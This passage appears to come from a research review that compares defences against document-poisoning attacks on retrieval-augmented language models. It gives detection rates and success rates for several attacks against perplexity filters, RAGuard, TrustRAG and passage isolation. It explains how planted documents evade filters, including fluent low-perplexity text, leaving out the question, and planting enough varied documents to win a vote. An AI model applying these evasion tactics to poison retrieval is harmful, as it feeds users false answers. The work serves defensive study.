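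Qian tested this filter on SilentRetrieval, the attack from May 2026 that plants one fluent document per question, and on three earlier attacks. Honest passages from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 28.4, measured with the older language model GPT-2, and 95 per cent scored below 48.6. Qian set the threshold at 50. The table also shows results for GPT-4 used as a filter and for a simplified version of RAGuard.

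| Attack | Average perplexity | Caught by perplexity | Caught by GPT-4 | Caught by simplified RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' tuned passages | 847 | 94.2% | 89.3% | 67.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 413 | 78.6% | 71.4% | 52.3% |
| GASLITE | 39 | 12.3% | 24.6% | 41.7% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32 | 8.7% | 14.2% | 34.2% |

The paper's main text gives the 94.2 per cent figure for a different attack, Joint-GCG, but its detailed results give it for Zhong and colleagues' passages. The figure for SilentRetrieval is 8.7 per cent throughout.

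The filter flagged 8.7 per cent of SilentRetrieval documents at a perplexity threshold of 50, but that threshold would also reject almost 5 per cent of honest passages from Natural Questions. It was therefore less than twice as likely to flag a malicious document as an honest one. Lowering the threshold would catch more malicious documents but also reject many more honest ones, because the two groups' average perplexities are only four points apart. Honest documents full of part numbers or computer code may also have high perplexity.

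People also found SilentRetrieval's documents hard to spot. In a study of 600 documents, ten people with experience in language research flagged 14.7 per cent of SilentRetrieval's documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3 per cent of honest documents and 56.7 per cent of PoisonedRAG's. The gap between SilentRetrieval's documents and honest ones could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.064$).

### CamoDocs against several filters

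*CamoDocs*, published in August 2026, describes an attack in which the planted documents neither repeat the question nor form a tight group. The researchers planted ten documents per question and tested the attack against seven defences. The table shows the range of success rates across three open models.

| Question set | Attack | Check for repeated question | TrustRAG | Average over seven defences |
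|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | CamoDocs | 75–78% | 23–29% | 61–63% |
| | PoisonedRAG | 8–9% | 8% | 44–46% |
| Natural Questions | CamoDocs | 39–40% | 9–11% | 32–35% |
| | PoisonedRAG | 7% | 6–7% | 42–46% |
| MS MARCO | CamoDocs | 26–28% | 16–21% | 25–26% |
| | PoisonedRAG | 10–12% | 12–14% | 43–45% |

CamoDocs always did better than PoisonedRAG against the check for repeated questions. Its average over all seven defences was higher than PoisonedRAG's only on HotpotQA, which is also the source of the headline results for GPT-5.4-mini (61.8 per cent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (55.1 per cent). This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that adding the question helped planted text rank highly on Natural Questions but made no difference on HotpotQA. Leaving out the question hides a document from that check but can also keep it out of the search results.

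TrustRAG was the strongest defence overall, but it can also remove most of the legitimate evidence. On NeoQA, which asks about fictional events that a model could not have learned in training, it discarded 91.5 per cent of the retrieved documents when there was no attack, and correct answers fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent. On HotpotQA, which the model can often answer from its training, they fell only from 49.1 to 43.7 per cent. Testing on questions the model can already answer can therefore make an aggressive filter look much less harmful than it would be on a company's private documents.

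The main comparison did not include a perplexity filter, which might have worked well. CamoDocs's documents had an average perplexity of about 401 under GPT-2, even after a step meant to make them more readable, while SilentRetrieval's documents usually stayed below a threshold of 50. The word changes that made CamoDocs's documents less alike also made them less natural. An attacker who wants to pass both similarity and perplexity filters has fewer words to choose from, though these results do not show how much less successful the attack would be.

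The researchers did not test CamoDocs against CleanBase, and ten documents per question could still leave groups of three for it to find.

### RAGuard and passage isolation

RAGuard tries to remove planted passages before the model reads them, whereas passage isolation does not need to identify them. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system returns the most common answer. A planted passage therefore cannot influence how the model reads the others, and it contributes only one answer to the count.

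Qian's results allow a rough comparison. The simplified RAGuard detector caught 34.2 per cent of SilentRetrieval's documents. If those were as likely to succeed as the ones it missed, removing them would lower the attack's success from 57.5 per cent to

$$57.5 \times (1 - 0.342) \approx 37.8 \text{ per cent}$$

Isolation with five passages lowered the attack's success rate to 38.2 per cent, almost the same as with the detector, but answers took five times as long. With ten passages, the rate fell to 31.4 per cent and answers took ten times as long. Qian gives no false-alarm rate for the detector and no figures for how isolation affects correct answers, so it is unclear which defence is worse for users.

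RAGuard had looked stronger against RIPRAG, cutting that attack's success rate to between 10 and 16 per cent. The simplified version may explain part of the difference, because Qian trained it only on examples from Zhong and colleagues' attack. Like other detectors that learn from known attacks, it did best on the kind it was trained on.

One planted passage in five can win the vote so often likely in part because many honest passages do not answer the question. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three passages in the top five that supported the correct answer. If one honest passage gives the right answer, three give no useful answer and the planted one gives the wrong answer, the vote is tied at one each.

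Isolation also works poorly for questions that need facts from two documents, since no single passage can answer them. A system could make an exception for these questions, but the planted passage would then share a prompt with the others again.

In Qian's tests, attacks succeeded least often, 21.3 per cent of the time, when hybrid retrieval and reranking were added to isolation with ten passages. This combination had 11 times the normal delay. Generating the separate answers in parallel could shorten the delay but would not reduce the amount of computation. Qian tested adapted attacks against reranking and hybrid retrieval but not against isolation, so an attacker who prepares for all three may succeed more than 21.3 per cent of the time.

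Planting more documents is the simplest way to beat a vote. With no defences in place, using three SilentRetrieval documents per question raised the attack's success rate from 57.5 to 69.2 per cent, and three are enough for a majority of five. RobustRAG, an isolation-based defence, assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious. In the *CamoDocs* tests on HotpotQA, attacks with ten planted documents per question succeeded against it 53 to 64 per cent of the time.

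Three is also the smallest group that CleanBase can flag. Isolation is therefore most useful against an attacker who plants one document, and CleanBase against one who plants several similar ones. To get past both, an attacker would need to plant enough documents to win the vote and make them different enough to avoid forming a clique. None of these studies tested the two defences together.
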